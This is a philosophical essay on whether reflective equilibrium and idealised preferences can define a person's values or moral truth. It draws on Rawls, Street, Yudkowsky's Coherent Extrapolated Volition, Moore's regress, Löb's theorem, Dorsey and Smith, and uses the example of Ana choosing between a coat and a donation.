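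A definition goes further than either use. One could define moral truth so that an act is right if and only if, and because, people would judge it right in wide reflective equilibrium. Or one could define only an agent's *values* this way, so that what Ana really values is whatever she would judge valuable in that state. In the terms used earlier, equilibrium constitutes value under these definitions, but at best tracks it when used only as a method.

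The difference matters most when there is more than one equilibrium. Rawls conceded that even a single person might have more than one, and that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If equilibrium is a method, a careful person can try to correct this source of error. But suppose it is a definition, and Ana would approve of the coat after hearing the cases in one order and disapprove after hearing them in another. Then there may be no fact about which verdict expresses her values.

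### Ana's three judgements

A small calculation shows how much may depend on the procedure. Suppose Ana makes three judgements, and we give each a weight for how confident she is:

- *Pond*: she must save a child drowning in front of her, even at the cost of an expensive coat (weight 5).
- *Coat*: she may buy the coat instead of donating the money to save a distant child (weight 3).
- *Distance*: how far away a child is makes no moral difference (weight 2).

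Suppose also that distance is the only difference she can see between the two children. Then the judgements are inconsistent. If she must give up a coat to save the near child, and distance is irrelevant, she must give up as much to save the far one.

*Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, explains that a person decides what to revise by what seems to her most likely to be correct, and that one might express this as her degrees of belief or commitment. So let the penalty for a revision include the weight of the judgement she gives up. The penalty should also reflect simplicity. If she keeps Pond and Distance, a single principle about saving lives covers both children, but if she gives up Distance, she needs an extra principle that nearness strengthens the duty. Let each extra principle add k to the penalty.

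| Ana gives up | Cost | If k = 0.5 | If k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coat | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance | 2 + k | 2.5 | 4 |

At k = 0.5, the smallest revision is to give up Distance, so Ana may buy the coat. At k = 2, the smallest revision is to give up Coat, so she must donate. The verdict changes at k = 1.

The numbers are illustrative, and the example doesn't depend on these particular figures. Ana knows the same facts and has the same confidence in each judgement at both values of k, so the penalty for an extra principle determines her "true values". Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) develop a formal model of the process in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, and remark that there have been almost no other attempts to make it exact.

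If reflective equilibrium is only a method, this is no stranger than two scientists choosing different theories because one cares more about simplicity. At least one of the scientists is wrong about the world. But if reflective equilibrium defines Ana's values, neither choice of k can misrepresent them unless something else about Ana makes one choice correct. Her attitude to simplicity is the obvious candidate, since Rawls allows considered judgements at every level of generality, including abstract ones about what a moral theory should be like. But that attitude would need a weight relative to her other judgements, and she could revise it too.

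Wide reflection can make k less important. Many people recoil from pushing a man to his death to save several others, but not from diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person. Peter Singer has argued that this is because our emotional responses evolved when people could kill only at close quarters, and he sees no moral significance in that. Ana might decide that her ease about the distant child has a similar origin, since for most of human history nobody could help a child overseas. If this reduced the weight of Coat to 1, giving it up would be the revision with the lowest penalty for any k of zero or more.

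It can also introduce new options. Suppose Ana comes across the argument that she is the only person who can reach the pond, whereas thousands could pay for the distant child's treatment. If she thinks this matters, she can keep all three judgements, and the only penalty is k for the additional principle. That penalty is smaller than the one for any revision in the table, both at k = 0.5 and at k = 2, so she may now buy the coat at either value. Her equilibrium therefore also depends on which arguments she has encountered, and nobody could encounter them all.

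### Whether the result is only tidied opinion

Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* brings together three versions of the charge that reflective equilibrium merely systematises the moral opinions people already have, made by Singer, R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt. Singer (1974) asked why we should test theories against our moral judgements when these may well come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. He added that if two societies start with different considered judgements, the method may make a different theory "valid" for each, and neither will be wrong.

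Hare (1973) complained that Rawls had shaped his theory at every point to fit his own intuitions, so its consequences unsurprisingly fitted them. People who share those intuitions can enjoy "a cosy unanimity" and think they have found the truth. Hare thought that the only theories we can check against people's moral judgements are anthropological ones, about what people *think* they ought to do.

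Brandt (1979) objected that firmly believing a moral conviction makes it no more credible than a fiction, and that fictions remain fictions even when they are coherent. His cognitive psychotherapy was meant to let us step outside our moral tradition and evaluate it from there.

Daniels's main reply is that the charge applies only to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, theories about persons, society and the origins of our beliefs can lead us to reject any of the judgements we started with, including those that Singer suspects. Daniels also argues that Brandt's objection applies to Brandt's own method. The upbringing that biased our moral judgements also shaped our desires, and testing desires against facts and logic needn't remove its influence. This is a strong point against Brandt, because a deep enough prejudice would survive his test.

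Reflective equilibrium doesn't show that considered judgements have any credibility to begin with. We trust observations in science partly because we can explain how things in the world cause them, and Daniels admits that nobody has a similar explanation for moral judgements. He suggests it is too early to demand one, and points out that we have none for mathematics or logic either. This may be enough to resist Brandt's claim that moral convictions count for nothing, but it gives little help in deciding how much weight to give them.

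T. M. Scanlon thinks a judgement gets its support from the process of reflection, in which a person examines it, compares the principles that would explain it, and perhaps changes it. An opinion that she merely happens to hold lacks this support. He accepts that the process can fail. Suppose a man begins with an unshakeable conviction that killing at random is a duty, and ends with a coherent theory in which it still is one. Scanlon thinks we can accept that the man searched conscientiously but deny that he is justified in his principles. In Scanlon's view, we should look for the point where the man's reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, Scanlon concludes that both views may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism and not relativism.

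Reflective equilibrium seems to give less guidance as it is widened to accommodate more. Singer later had no objection to an equilibrium wide enough to allow the rejection of all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thought this made the method trivial, because it would include every other method. Scanlon grants that the charge of emptiness is largely correct, but maintains that the method still rules out both treating some class of judgements as justified in advance and leaving some class out. Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, similarly argues that nobody who regards certain beliefs as beyond question can be using the method.

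These replies defend the method reasonably well, but someone who uses equilibrium to define moral truth can't treat the random killer as Scanlon does. Scanlon can call the killer mistaken because the truth about killing doesn't depend on where the killer's reflection ends. If it did, killing at random would be right for him. Schmidt notes that Singer, in his early criticism, read Rawls in roughly this way, as making coherence a test of truth as well as of justification. Singer's objection applies fully to such a view.

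This objection has much less force against a definition of the agent's values. An account of the killer's values *should* depend on attitudes he already has, however he acquired them, and it would be a poor account if it attributed Scanlon's values to him.

### What follows from an agent's own standpoint

Sharon Street accepts this dependence on the agent and extends it from values to reasons and moral truth. On her version of *constructivism*, something is valuable for an agent if its value follows from within the agent's practical standpoint, meaning all the agent's judgements about what is valuable and what there is reason to do. According to Kantymir's summary of the view in *Varieties of Objectivity* (2016), moral truth is the outcome of considering all one's normative commitments in reflective equilibrium.

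Suppose Ana judges that she has reason to protect children from serious harm, and a donation would protect one. Then she has some reason to donate, whether or not she has noticed. She can therefore be wrong about what is valuable for her, even though her error depends only on her own standpoint and the non-evaluative facts. On this account, what is valuable for her depends on what her commitments support, not on what vivid repetition would cause her to want, so the change in Gibbard's diner need not count.

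However, people's commitments conflict, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Together, Pond, Coat and Distance entail both that Ana may buy the coat and that she may not. She has to repair her standpoint before it yields an answer, and as the calculation showed, she can do this in more than one way. To deal with this, Street appeals to the nature of valuing itself. For example, someone who sees no reason at all to take the necessary means to an end doesn't count as valuing that end. This gives a standard that any agent has to meet simply because she values things. It is hard to see how this standard could determine exactly how much an extra principle should count against a repair, so on Street's view it may often be indeterminate what is valuable for someone.

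Kantymir objects that personal values can't explain the authority of moral claims. When we say that the random killer must not kill, we seem to mean that he has a reason not to, no matter what he cares about. Street can say that *we* have every reason to stop him, but if his outlook is coherent and contains nothing that opposes killing, she can't say that he has overlooked a reason of his own. Kantymir still counts it in Street's favour that she doesn't make moral truths depend on a mysterious way of knowing them or place them too far from the practical standpoint.

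### Extrapolated volition

Another definition of what people would want on reflection began as a proposal about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal designers should give an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. His answer relies on a distinction between what a person chooses and what the person would choose if improved.

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. As in Williams's petrol case, the correction is so small that we would just say Fred wants box B. Other questions need a longer extrapolation. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer, he would need years of education before he could say how to design an AI, and present-day Fred might hardly recognise the person who gave the answer.

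Yudkowsky uses three measures for how an extrapolation can go wrong or become doubtful. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has only a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a lot of education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

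The definition itself has eight clauses. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is our wish if we met four conditions:

- We "knew more". This is the change that would make Fred ask for box B.
- We "thought faster". Given another week to think, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a much simpler way. Yudkowsky also includes thinking *better* here.
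- We "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve and says that it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
- We "had grown up farther together". People form their values among other people, so the extrapolation shouldn't model what each would become alone in a padded cell.

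Two more clauses restrict which results count. The extrapolation must *converge*, which for Yudkowsky means that it must not depend on choices humanity hasn't yet made. Where it does, the AI should leave the options open. Our wishes must also *cohere*, meaning that different people's volitions support each other instead of interfering.

The last two clauses concern the procedure. It should extrapolate us "as we wish that extrapolated", so it determines which of Fred's desires he would want it to take into account before working out what they imply. It should also interpret the result as we wish, which allows it to rewrite or replace itself. These clauses give people some control over their own idealisation, but people can't choose the initial procedure. Yudkowsky describes that procedure only as "something complicated", and warns that calling a process volition-extrapolating doesn't make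 it so. Even a process that ignored Fred's actual desires could be given that name.

For Ana, knowing more would play the same role as full information. If she thought faster, she would see that Pond, Coat and Distance conflict, and if she wishes she were more generous, the third condition favours the child. If we still could not predict how much she would come to care about simplicity, there would be spread in her volition about the coat, and the extrapolation should report this instead of choosing a value for k. That is better than a procedure that hides the choice, although someone still has to decide how to model the changes in Ana.

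### Convergence across people

The requirement of coherence most clearly distinguishes this proposal from a definition of one agent's values. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls seemed to expect that people might all reach the same wide equilibrium. He later gave up that expectation, because people who reason freely about complex questions from different experience will go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree either, and he makes the AI's action depend on how much they agree.

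Coherence increases as more people's extrapolated volitions agree and as they support their wishes more strongly. It decreases as others disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely or call a programmer rather than guess.

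This caution makes sense in instructions for a powerful machine, but it would be odd in a definition of moral truth. If extrapolated people disagreed about whether Ana may buy the coat, an AI could reasonably leave her alone, but the question of what she may do could still have an answer. It also doesn't seem that an act should need more support to be obligatory than to be forbidden. Yudkowsky offered the 2004 definition as a goal for an AI and later gave a separate account of the word "right", so these aren't objections to how he used the definition.

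The word "wish" suggests that R is a desire here. But when Yudkowsky explains why Fred doesn't really want Steve dead, he relies on Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing and on Fred's hope of becoming a better person. An extrapolation that includes moral beliefs and ideals like these has to cover what Fred would come to believe is right as well as what he would come to want.

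## The objection that moral belief becomes belief about belief

An extrapolation that covers Fred's moral beliefs has to predict what he would come to believe is right. Suppose we define what is right for Fred as whatever he would then believe is right. We need to say what that belief would be about, and the definition suggests that it would be about his own improved beliefs. G. E. Moore argued in *Ethics* (1912) that an answer of this kind leaves a person with nothing to believe.

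### Moore's regress

Moore's target is a simpler theory, with no idealisation in it. On this theory, to judge an act right is just to judge that somebody thinks it right, where the somebody may be the speaker, the speaker's society or anyone at all. His objection doesn't depend on anything special about morality, so he states it for any thing A and any property B. With Ana as the believer, it goes like this:

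1. Suppose that when Ana believes that A is B, what she believes is merely that somebody believes that A is B.
2. That somebody also has a belief that A is B. By the same supposition, what he believes is merely that somebody believes that A is B.
3. So what Ana believes is that somebody believes that somebody believes that A is B.
4. The words "A is B" still come at the end, and we can replace them again in the same way, without limit.
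5. However many replacements we make, we never reach anything that the last person in the series believes.
6. Someone who believes only that somebody believes that somebody believes, and so on for ever, believes nothing.
7. So if the supposition were true, Ana could not believe that A is B.

People do believe that acts are right. Moore concludes that believing an act is right can't be the same as believing that you or someone else believes it is right.

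Step 4 relies on a strong reading of the theory. We can't usually swap one description for another inside a report of someone's belief. Ana may believe that the charity's founder is honest without believing that the man opposite her on the bus is honest, even if he is the founder. Moore can make the swap because, on the strong reading, the two things believed are the same. His argument therefore applies directly only to accounts of what moral words mean.

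One might also question step 6, since some endless series of beliefs are harmless. Two people looking at a candle may each believe that it is lit, believe that the other believes this, and so on. But their series starts from the candle, while Moore's has no starting point. Even if a person could have a belief like Moore's, it would be useless as a moral belief. "The coat is permissible" and "the coat is forbidden" would both turn into the same endless series, which would not include the coat, so if Ana changed her mind about the coat, her belief would stay the same.

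Adding a further condition doesn't help. W. D. Ross posed a dilemma for views that build a belief in rightness into rightness itself. Suppose an act is right only if it relieves suffering and the agent believes it right. If she believes that relieving suffering is enough to make her act right, her belief is false, because the act's rightness also depends on her believing it right. If she believes that the whole condition holds, her belief has to include a belief that includes a further belief, and the series is endless again.

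Moore distinguishes the theory about thoughts from the theory that moral judgements report feelings. He thinks people confuse them partly because "approve" can mean either having a feeling towards an act or thinking it right. If "right" meant "I have a warm feeling towards this", we could substitute the definition once and stop, because a warm feeling is not a belief that the act is right. Moore also rejects the theory about feelings, but for other reasons, chiefly that it would make moral disagreement impossible.

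He also explains why the theory about thoughts attracts people. When Ana asserts that the coat is permissible, she *expresses* the fact that she thinks so, but she *means* that the coat is permissible. The same is true when she asserts that it is raining. Someone who retorts "you mean you *think* it's permissible" is usually only pointing out that she doesn't know.

### The ideal self in the same position

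An idealised version of the theory would be:

> Giving the money is right if and only if informed Ana would believe that giving the money is right.

If this is what Ana believes when she believes that giving is right, we can again replace the words "giving is right". She believes that informed Ana would believe that informed Ana would believe, and so on. Because of the words "informed" and "would", her belief no longer guarantees its own truth, and she can look for evidence about it, for instance by asking people who have worked in the clinic what they now think. But these words describe only the believer and her conditions, so repeating them at every stage never adds anything about the money for her to believe.

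Idealisation also makes no difference for informed Ana herself. She presumably knows that she is informed, so when she asks what she would believe if she were informed, she is just asking what she believes. This makes her version of the definition the one Moore attacked.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has described idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess in metaethics, illustrates this with a toy version of the view, on which something is good if you would believe it good with full information. Suppose you have full information and wonder whether pleasure is good. On this view, you are wondering whether you would think it good with full information. Since you already have full information, that becomes the question of whether you do think it good. But the answer depends on whether pleasure is good, which is the question you started with.

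Carlsmith points out that you can still escape the circle, because if you somehow come to believe that pleasure is good, then by the definition you are right. But the definition gives you no reason to believe this rather than its opposite. He finds the same circle in the rule that you should do whatever you would do if fully informed, when the informed agent is herself trying to do what she should. So belief isn't the only attitude that creates the circle, but it is an obvious one, because someone deciding what to believe is trying to get something right.

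H. L. A. Hart made a related point about a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Spectators can use this rule to work out the score, but the scorer can't use it to decide whether the ball crossed the line. If he decides by watching the ball, he is following a different rule. Similarly, Ana can treat informed Ana's verdict as the answer to her question, but informed Ana has to think about something else, such as the child. If informed Ana concludes from this that giving is right, she seems to mean something by "right" that the definition leaves out.

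Will Sawin appeals to this intuition in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. Sawin holds that "I ought to do X" means something, and that it doesn't mean "I think I ought to do X" or "I would think so if I were smarter". A philosopher who lacks the intuition need not accept this. Moore's argument has an advantage here because it starts from the definition itself and doesn't rely on people noticing what they mean.

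### Eight consistent answers

We can set aside what moral believers believe and ask only whether the definition settles which things are good. Suppose Ana has three options: to buy the coat, to give away all the money, or to buy a cheaper coat and give away the rest. Let G(x) mean that option x is good, and B(x) that the ideal self believes x good. The definition gives us, for each option:

> G(x) if and only if B(x).

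We also need to know what the ideal self believes. A natural suggestion is that she is free from error and ignorance, so that she believes exactly what is true. About goodness, this amounts to:

> B(x) if and only if G(x).

But this is the same condition. Each option may be good and believed good, or neither, and the options don't constrain each other. With three options there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 consistent assignments. One makes all three options good, three make exactly two good, three make exactly one good, and one makes none good. Neither condition selects one of the eight.

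More facts about the child or the coat would not help, because neither condition refers to them. If we also require that exactly one option is good, three assignments are left, and we still can't tell whether the good option is the coat, the gift or the compromise. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same defect. We can suppose that it is true or that it is false without contradicting ourselves, and no further fact would settle which it is.

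We can describe an ideal proofreader as one who marks all and only the misspelt words, because we can look up the correct spellings in a dictionary. If the ideal self's beliefs constitute value, we have no such independent standard for checking those beliefs.

A defender can reply by describing the ideal self by something other than her accuracy. We might give her Ana's psychology and put her through Brandt's four steps, or have her make the smallest revision that reconciles Pond, Coat and Distance. On Street's view, we would describe her by what follows from Ana's other commitments. Then there may be a fact about whether B(x) holds for each option, and from that we can tell whether G(x) holds. This seems to be the only kind of reply that could fill the gap, though it has a drawback.

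Ana's starting judgements are moral beliefs too. If the definition gives their content, then Pond is a belief that informed Ana would believe she must save the drowning child, and its weight of 5 measures Ana's confidence about where the procedure will end. The procedure would then balance forecasts of its own result, and several different results might each confirm the forecasts that led to them. Avoiding this requires Ana's starting judgements to be about children and coats, as they appear to be.

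### When ideal belief is provability

To see whether a perfectly logical ideal self would do better, we can model her as a formal system and count her as believing exactly what the system can prove. The system must be consistent, contain basic arithmetic, and have axioms that a machine could list. Such a system can refer to its own proofs by using numbers as codes for sentences. □S means "S is provable in this system".

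For any option X, a standard construction yields a sentence G such that the system proves:

> G if and only if □G.

G amounts to "this very sentence is provable". If we use G to stand for "X is good", we have a formal version of the definition, on which X is good if and only if the ideal self believes that X is good. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether sentences like G are provable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a general theorem:

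> If the system proves "if □S, then S", then the system proves S.

The system does prove "if □G, then G", since that is half of the condition on G. So G is a theorem.

Löb's theorem is surprising, but it follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proved "if □S, then S" but couldn't prove S. Then we could add "not S" to its axioms without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system would prove that S is unprovable in the original one. But that is equivalent to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

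This proof works for any X, so the system proves that buying the coat is good, that giving the money is good, and that torturing the child is good. If we define "bad" in the same way, with a sentence that holds if and only if it is provable, the system also proves that each of these things is bad. Adding an axiom that nothing is both good and bad, to prevent this, makes the system inconsistent.

This doesn't show that informed Ana would approve of torture, because a human ideal self is not a formal system. She could refuse to conclude that an act is right merely because she would be correct if she did. But she would then be relying on a further standard for moral belief, which the definition doesn't supply. The eight assignments left every answer open, whereas here the ideal self gets a definite answer without considering the options.

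### Dorsey's case for belief

There are nevertheless good reasons to want a belief-based account, at least of well-being. Dale Dorsey defends one in *Subjectivism without Desire* (The Philosophical Review, 2012). He starts from the view that something is good for a person if and only if, and to the extent that, she values it under the proper conditions. He argues that valuing something consists in believing that it is good for oneself, whereas most subjectivists have assumed that it consists in desiring the thing. He calls the resulting view *judgement subjectivism*.

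Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, spells out the conditions Dorsey prefers, which are roughly these:

> X is good for A if and only if A would believe that X is good for A, once A's beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways X might be.

The coherence condition deals with someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for her but that none of the things philosophers do are good for her. The consideration condition deals with someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for her, but only because she expects it to bring fame and fortune.

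Dorsey's main argument starts from the familiar idea that nothing can be good for a person who doesn't care about it. A recovering addict desires the drug but doesn't value taking it. On a desire-based account, taking it is still good for him in one respect. Dorsey thinks this makes the addict's good alien to him, because his beliefs about what is good for him represent his point of view better than his cravings do. This argument is persuasive against accounts that count every actual desire, but less so against accounts that count only the desires a person would have after reflection.

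A belief-based account also escapes a paradox about desire, which Davies (2023) describes in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*. A man called Epimenides wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. If his life does go badly, the second desire is satisfied, so his life scores −5 + 10 = 5 and goes well. If it goes well, both desires are frustrated, so his life scores −5 − 10 = −15 and goes badly. Either assumption leads to a contradiction.

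Suppose that Epimenides has beliefs about his good instead of these desires. It is incoherent to believe that something is good for you because it is bad for you. The coherence condition therefore excludes his second belief, and his life goes badly because he never got the apple.

This advantage depends on beliefs about one's good having content of their own. We can see that Epimenides' belief is incoherent because we understand "good for me" and "bad for me" as opposites. If these phrases meant only "I would believe it good for me" and "I would believe it bad for me", it would be hard to see the conflict. Predicting that one would hold two beliefs is incoherent only if the beliefs conflict, and we would have to examine their content to know whether they do. So anyone who takes Dorsey's formula as an account of the content of beliefs about one's good cannot use his best argument about structure.

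Davies thinks the escape is only partial anyway. Suppose Pythagoras makes several judgements about what is good for him, and exactly nine come true. He also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his good came true. If this last judgement comes true, the total is ten, which is not fewer than ten, so it doesn't come true. If it doesn't come true, the total is nine, so it does. The definition therefore allows no consistent answer for Pythagoras, whereas it allowed eight for Ana.

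Excluding Pythagoras's judgement as incoherent is awkward, because it could easily have come true if he had been less successful. Davies compares him to a customer who judges that it would be good to have each of two cakes but can afford only one. Her judgements are consistent with each other but clash with her circumstances. However, the puzzle gives no reason to prefer desires to judgements, because Pythagoras could also *want* fewer than ten of his desires to come true.

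### People who believe that nothing is good for them

Kelley's own objection concerns people who hold no beliefs of the required kind. As a graduate student, Felicity took a seminar that convinced her that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She went on to have a happy marriage, loving children, a distinguished career as a philosophy professor and a peaceful death at eighty-five. Mallory came to the same conclusion, then spent the rest of her life in a secret prison where her captors tortured her daily. Neither would change her mind however coherent her beliefs were or however fully she considered her life. Judgement subjectivism therefore implies that nothing after they reached this conclusion benefited Felicity or harmed Mallory, and that Felicity's later years were no better for her than Mallory's were for Mallory.

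These verdicts are very hard to accept, and the example isn't entirely fanciful, since Kelley notes that on one interpretation Moore thought nothing is good *for* anyone. Eden Lin had earlier raised a similar problem about newborn babies, who can be well or badly off but presumably have no beliefs about their own good. Dorsey replied that what relates a creature to its good may change when it becomes able to value things. As Kelley observes, this can't explain Felicity's case, because she is able to form such beliefs and has decided against them.

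Felicity's case also illustrates the gap. Her ideal self believes of every option that it isn't good for her, so by the definition none of them is. That is the last of the eight assignments, and judgement subjectivists have no ground for calling it a mistake. Yet Felicity was convinced by arguments about the metaphysics of value. If "good for me" had meant "what I would believe good for me", she should have studied her own psychology instead.

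### Moral belief identified by its role

The word "good" appears on both sides of Dorsey's formula, but that alone doesn't make it useless. Some philosophers, including Humberstone and Burgess, distinguish harmful from harmless circularity. Suppose someone defines a cow as whatever a certain farmer *knows* to be a cow. To confirm that he knows an animal is a cow, we would first have to confirm that it is one. If the definition instead used what he *believes* to be a cow, we could ask him. Similarly, we could find out what Ana believes is good without first finding out what is good.

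This lets an observer use the formula, but it doesn't explain what the farmer believes when he points at an animal. If he had learnt the word "cow" only from the definition, he would have nothing to look for. A defender of belief-based accounts needs a way to identify moral beliefs without relying on the definition for their content.

One way is to describe what moral beliefs do. Let M be the state that people typically reach by weighing up how their options would affect everyone, that disposes them to choose accordingly, that makes them feel guilty if they don't, and that they are prepared to defend to others. If some of these descriptions contain further moral words, we can define the whole group of moral attitudes together by their relations to each other and to behaviour, as David Lewis proposed for the terms of a scientific theory. We can then write:

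> Giving the money is right if and only if informed Ana would be in M towards giving the money.

This escapes the regress because the condition no longer contains the word "right", so there is nothing to replace. Even if we insist that a person in M believes that informed Ana would be in M, the description ends, because we have picked out M by what it does rather than by what it is about. This approach also separates "right" from "wrong", which the Löb construction could not do. It can do so because believing that an act is wrong has different effects on what people choose and regret than believing that it is right.

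It is harder to say which parts of the role matter most. Felicity pursues her career and marries for love, so if we go mainly by how people choose and plan, we may have to say that she believes these things are good for her, whatever she tells her students. *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare* (2022) gives this answer some support by arguing that a typical desire includes judgements about welfare. Kelley resists the answer because Felicity may simply want pleasure for its own sake and expect marriage to bring it. Even if wanting something involves its seeming good, she needn't believe that it is good.

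The addict is a problem for the behavioural answer in any case, because he also pursues what he wants, sometimes with great ingenuity, and Dorsey's argument depends on denying that he believes the drug is good for him. If we go mainly by what people sincerely accept on reflection, we get the right result for the addict, but Felicity again has no such beliefs. Perhaps a role with several parts could treat them differently, since the addict regrets his craving and Felicity doesn't regret her marriage, but this would use regret to explain much of what belief was supposed to explain.

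The role is also hard to combine with the content that the definition assigns. Beliefs normally respond to evidence for what they represent. If M is a belief about what informed Ana would think, it should respond to evidence about her. But informed Ana has only herself to consult, so she is back in Carlsmith's circle. If M instead responds to the child's illness and the price of the treatment, as moral beliefs do in ordinary life, it doesn't behave like a belief about informed Ana. So picking out moral belief by its role stops Moore's regress only if we stop using the definition to say what moral believers believe. M could still be a belief about something else, or it could be closer to a desire.

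## The reply that the ideal self's attitude is a desire

The difficulties with belief give a defender of idealised preferences good reason to put a desire in slot R. The definition then reads:

> Giving the money is right if and only if informed Ana would want the money to go to the child.

Treating the ideal self's attitude as a desire stops Moore's regress, as a definition in terms of feelings would, because we replace the words "giving is right" once and they don't reappear. Ana believes that her informed self would want the money to go to the child, and the object of that desire is an event involving the money and the child. The definition also no longer leaves eight answers open, because we can describe what informed Ana wants without first deciding what is good.

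This reply only works for desires that we can describe without moral words. If informed Ana's only relevant desire were to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, the account would be back in Carlsmith's circle. So it has to rely on her other desires, such as a desire that the child live.

### Lewis on wanting to want

In Lewis's definition of value, the ideal conditions are the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that is humanly possible, and to value something is to desire to desire it. Put together:

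> X is a value if and only if we would be disposed, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with X, to desire to desire X.

Imaginative acquaintance with something takes more than having a report of it. Ana has some if she can picture what recovery would be like for the child and the family. Lewis rejects the suggestion that valuing a thing is believing it valuable, because that would make the definition circular. Valuing isn't plain desire either, since an addict like the one in Dorsey's example desires the drug without desiring to desire it.

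Suppose Ana thinks the child's recovery would be good. On this account, she believes that she and people like her would want to want the recovery if they imagined it fully. She can believe this while wanting the coat much more. We learn less from the account about her belief that the coat is permissible, because Lewis is defining value in general. In the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Michael Smith treats a theory of rightness as something we would have to derive from a theory of value and further premises.

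Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* explains the appeal of this odd formula. If we desire what we desire to desire, then anyone who believes something is good has a motive to promote it. But we don't always desire what we desire to desire, so the motive can be missing, as when someone is too depressed to pursue what she still thinks worthwhile.

Wanting to want something isn't quite the same as valuing it. If a rich eccentric offered Ana a fortune to want a saucer of mud, she might want to want the mud but see no value in it. Lewis could exclude this case by ignoring desires we want to have only for the sake of something else. A harder problem, which Watson raised against Harry Frankfurt's similar view, is that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. Ana wants the coat, and she also wants to stop caring about coats. Why does her wish to stop caring show what she values, when her craving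 for the coat doesn't? The natural answer is that she wants to stop because she thinks other things matter more, but that is a belief about what matters.

### Smith on what a fully rational self would want

Smith developed his own account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Its central claim is roughly this:

> A has a reason to do X in circumstances C if and only if A's fully rational self would want A to do X in C.

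As in Railton's definition, the ideal self is an adviser. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that it is fully rational because its desires are immune to reasoned criticism. The conditions for this do not refer to goodness. The ideal self makes no mistakes about how to achieve things. It wants the means to its ends in proportion to how much it wants the ends and how confident it is that the means will work. It has imagined the outcomes vividly, and its desires are suitably general and form a coherent, unified set.

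People could meet all of these conditions and still want very different things, and Smith thought this would make morality relative to the person. He therefore added that fully rational selves would converge on the same desires for ends. The convergence has to include every possible fully rational being. If everyone who actually exists wanted only as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident, and moral facts based on it would have been different if people had happened to want something else.

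So when Ana judges that she has a reason to give the money, she believes that her fully rational self would want her, as she actually is, to give it, and that any other fully rational self would want the same of anyone in her circumstances. The reason is moral if the desire is about a suitable subject, such as people's flourishing, or equal concern and respect. Smith admits that he didn't work out in 1994 how rightness relates to permissibility. Presumably, believing that Ana may buy the coat means believing that fully rational selves would have no moral desire for her not to buy it.

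Smith also argued that Ana's judgement should move her. If she believes that she would want to give the money if her desires were fully coherent, but has no desire to give it, then having that desire would make her attitudes fit together better. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, doubts that this is enough. A person may know what a fully rational agent would do, but also know that she is weak and sensibly decide not to try it. Smith replies that the adviser takes her weakness into account. Jaffro answers that her circumstances must then include how rational she is, so fewer people will share her reasons than Smith's talk of convergence suggests. This seems correct, but Smith can accept it, because two people with the same weakness would still have the same reasons.

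### Belief behind the desire

It is less clear why fully rational selves should converge. Smith explained this in 1994 by claiming that desires follow beliefs about what is desirable. As people argue about ethics, they give up beliefs that the arguments don't support, and their desires change to match. At the limit of this process, they would all have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and so the same desires.

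But this puts moral belief back into the ideal self. On Smith's analysis, to believe that the child's recovery is desirable is to believe that fully rational selves would converge on wanting it. So these selves would converge on a desire by forming beliefs about which desires they will converge on. This is the same circle as Carlsmith's, except that it involves a whole community of ideal agents instead of one agent consulting herself.

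Smith now accepts that the explanation fails, for a reason he credits to Kelly and McGrath. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with a coherent set of utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with an equally coherent set based on what people could agree to. To find out whether either is fully rational, we need to know whose premises were credible. We can't say that the credible premises are the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because convergence among the fully rational was supposed to settle what is desirable. In 1994 Smith said that people who fail to converge are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never showed how to recognise either fault without already knowing which conclusions are correct.

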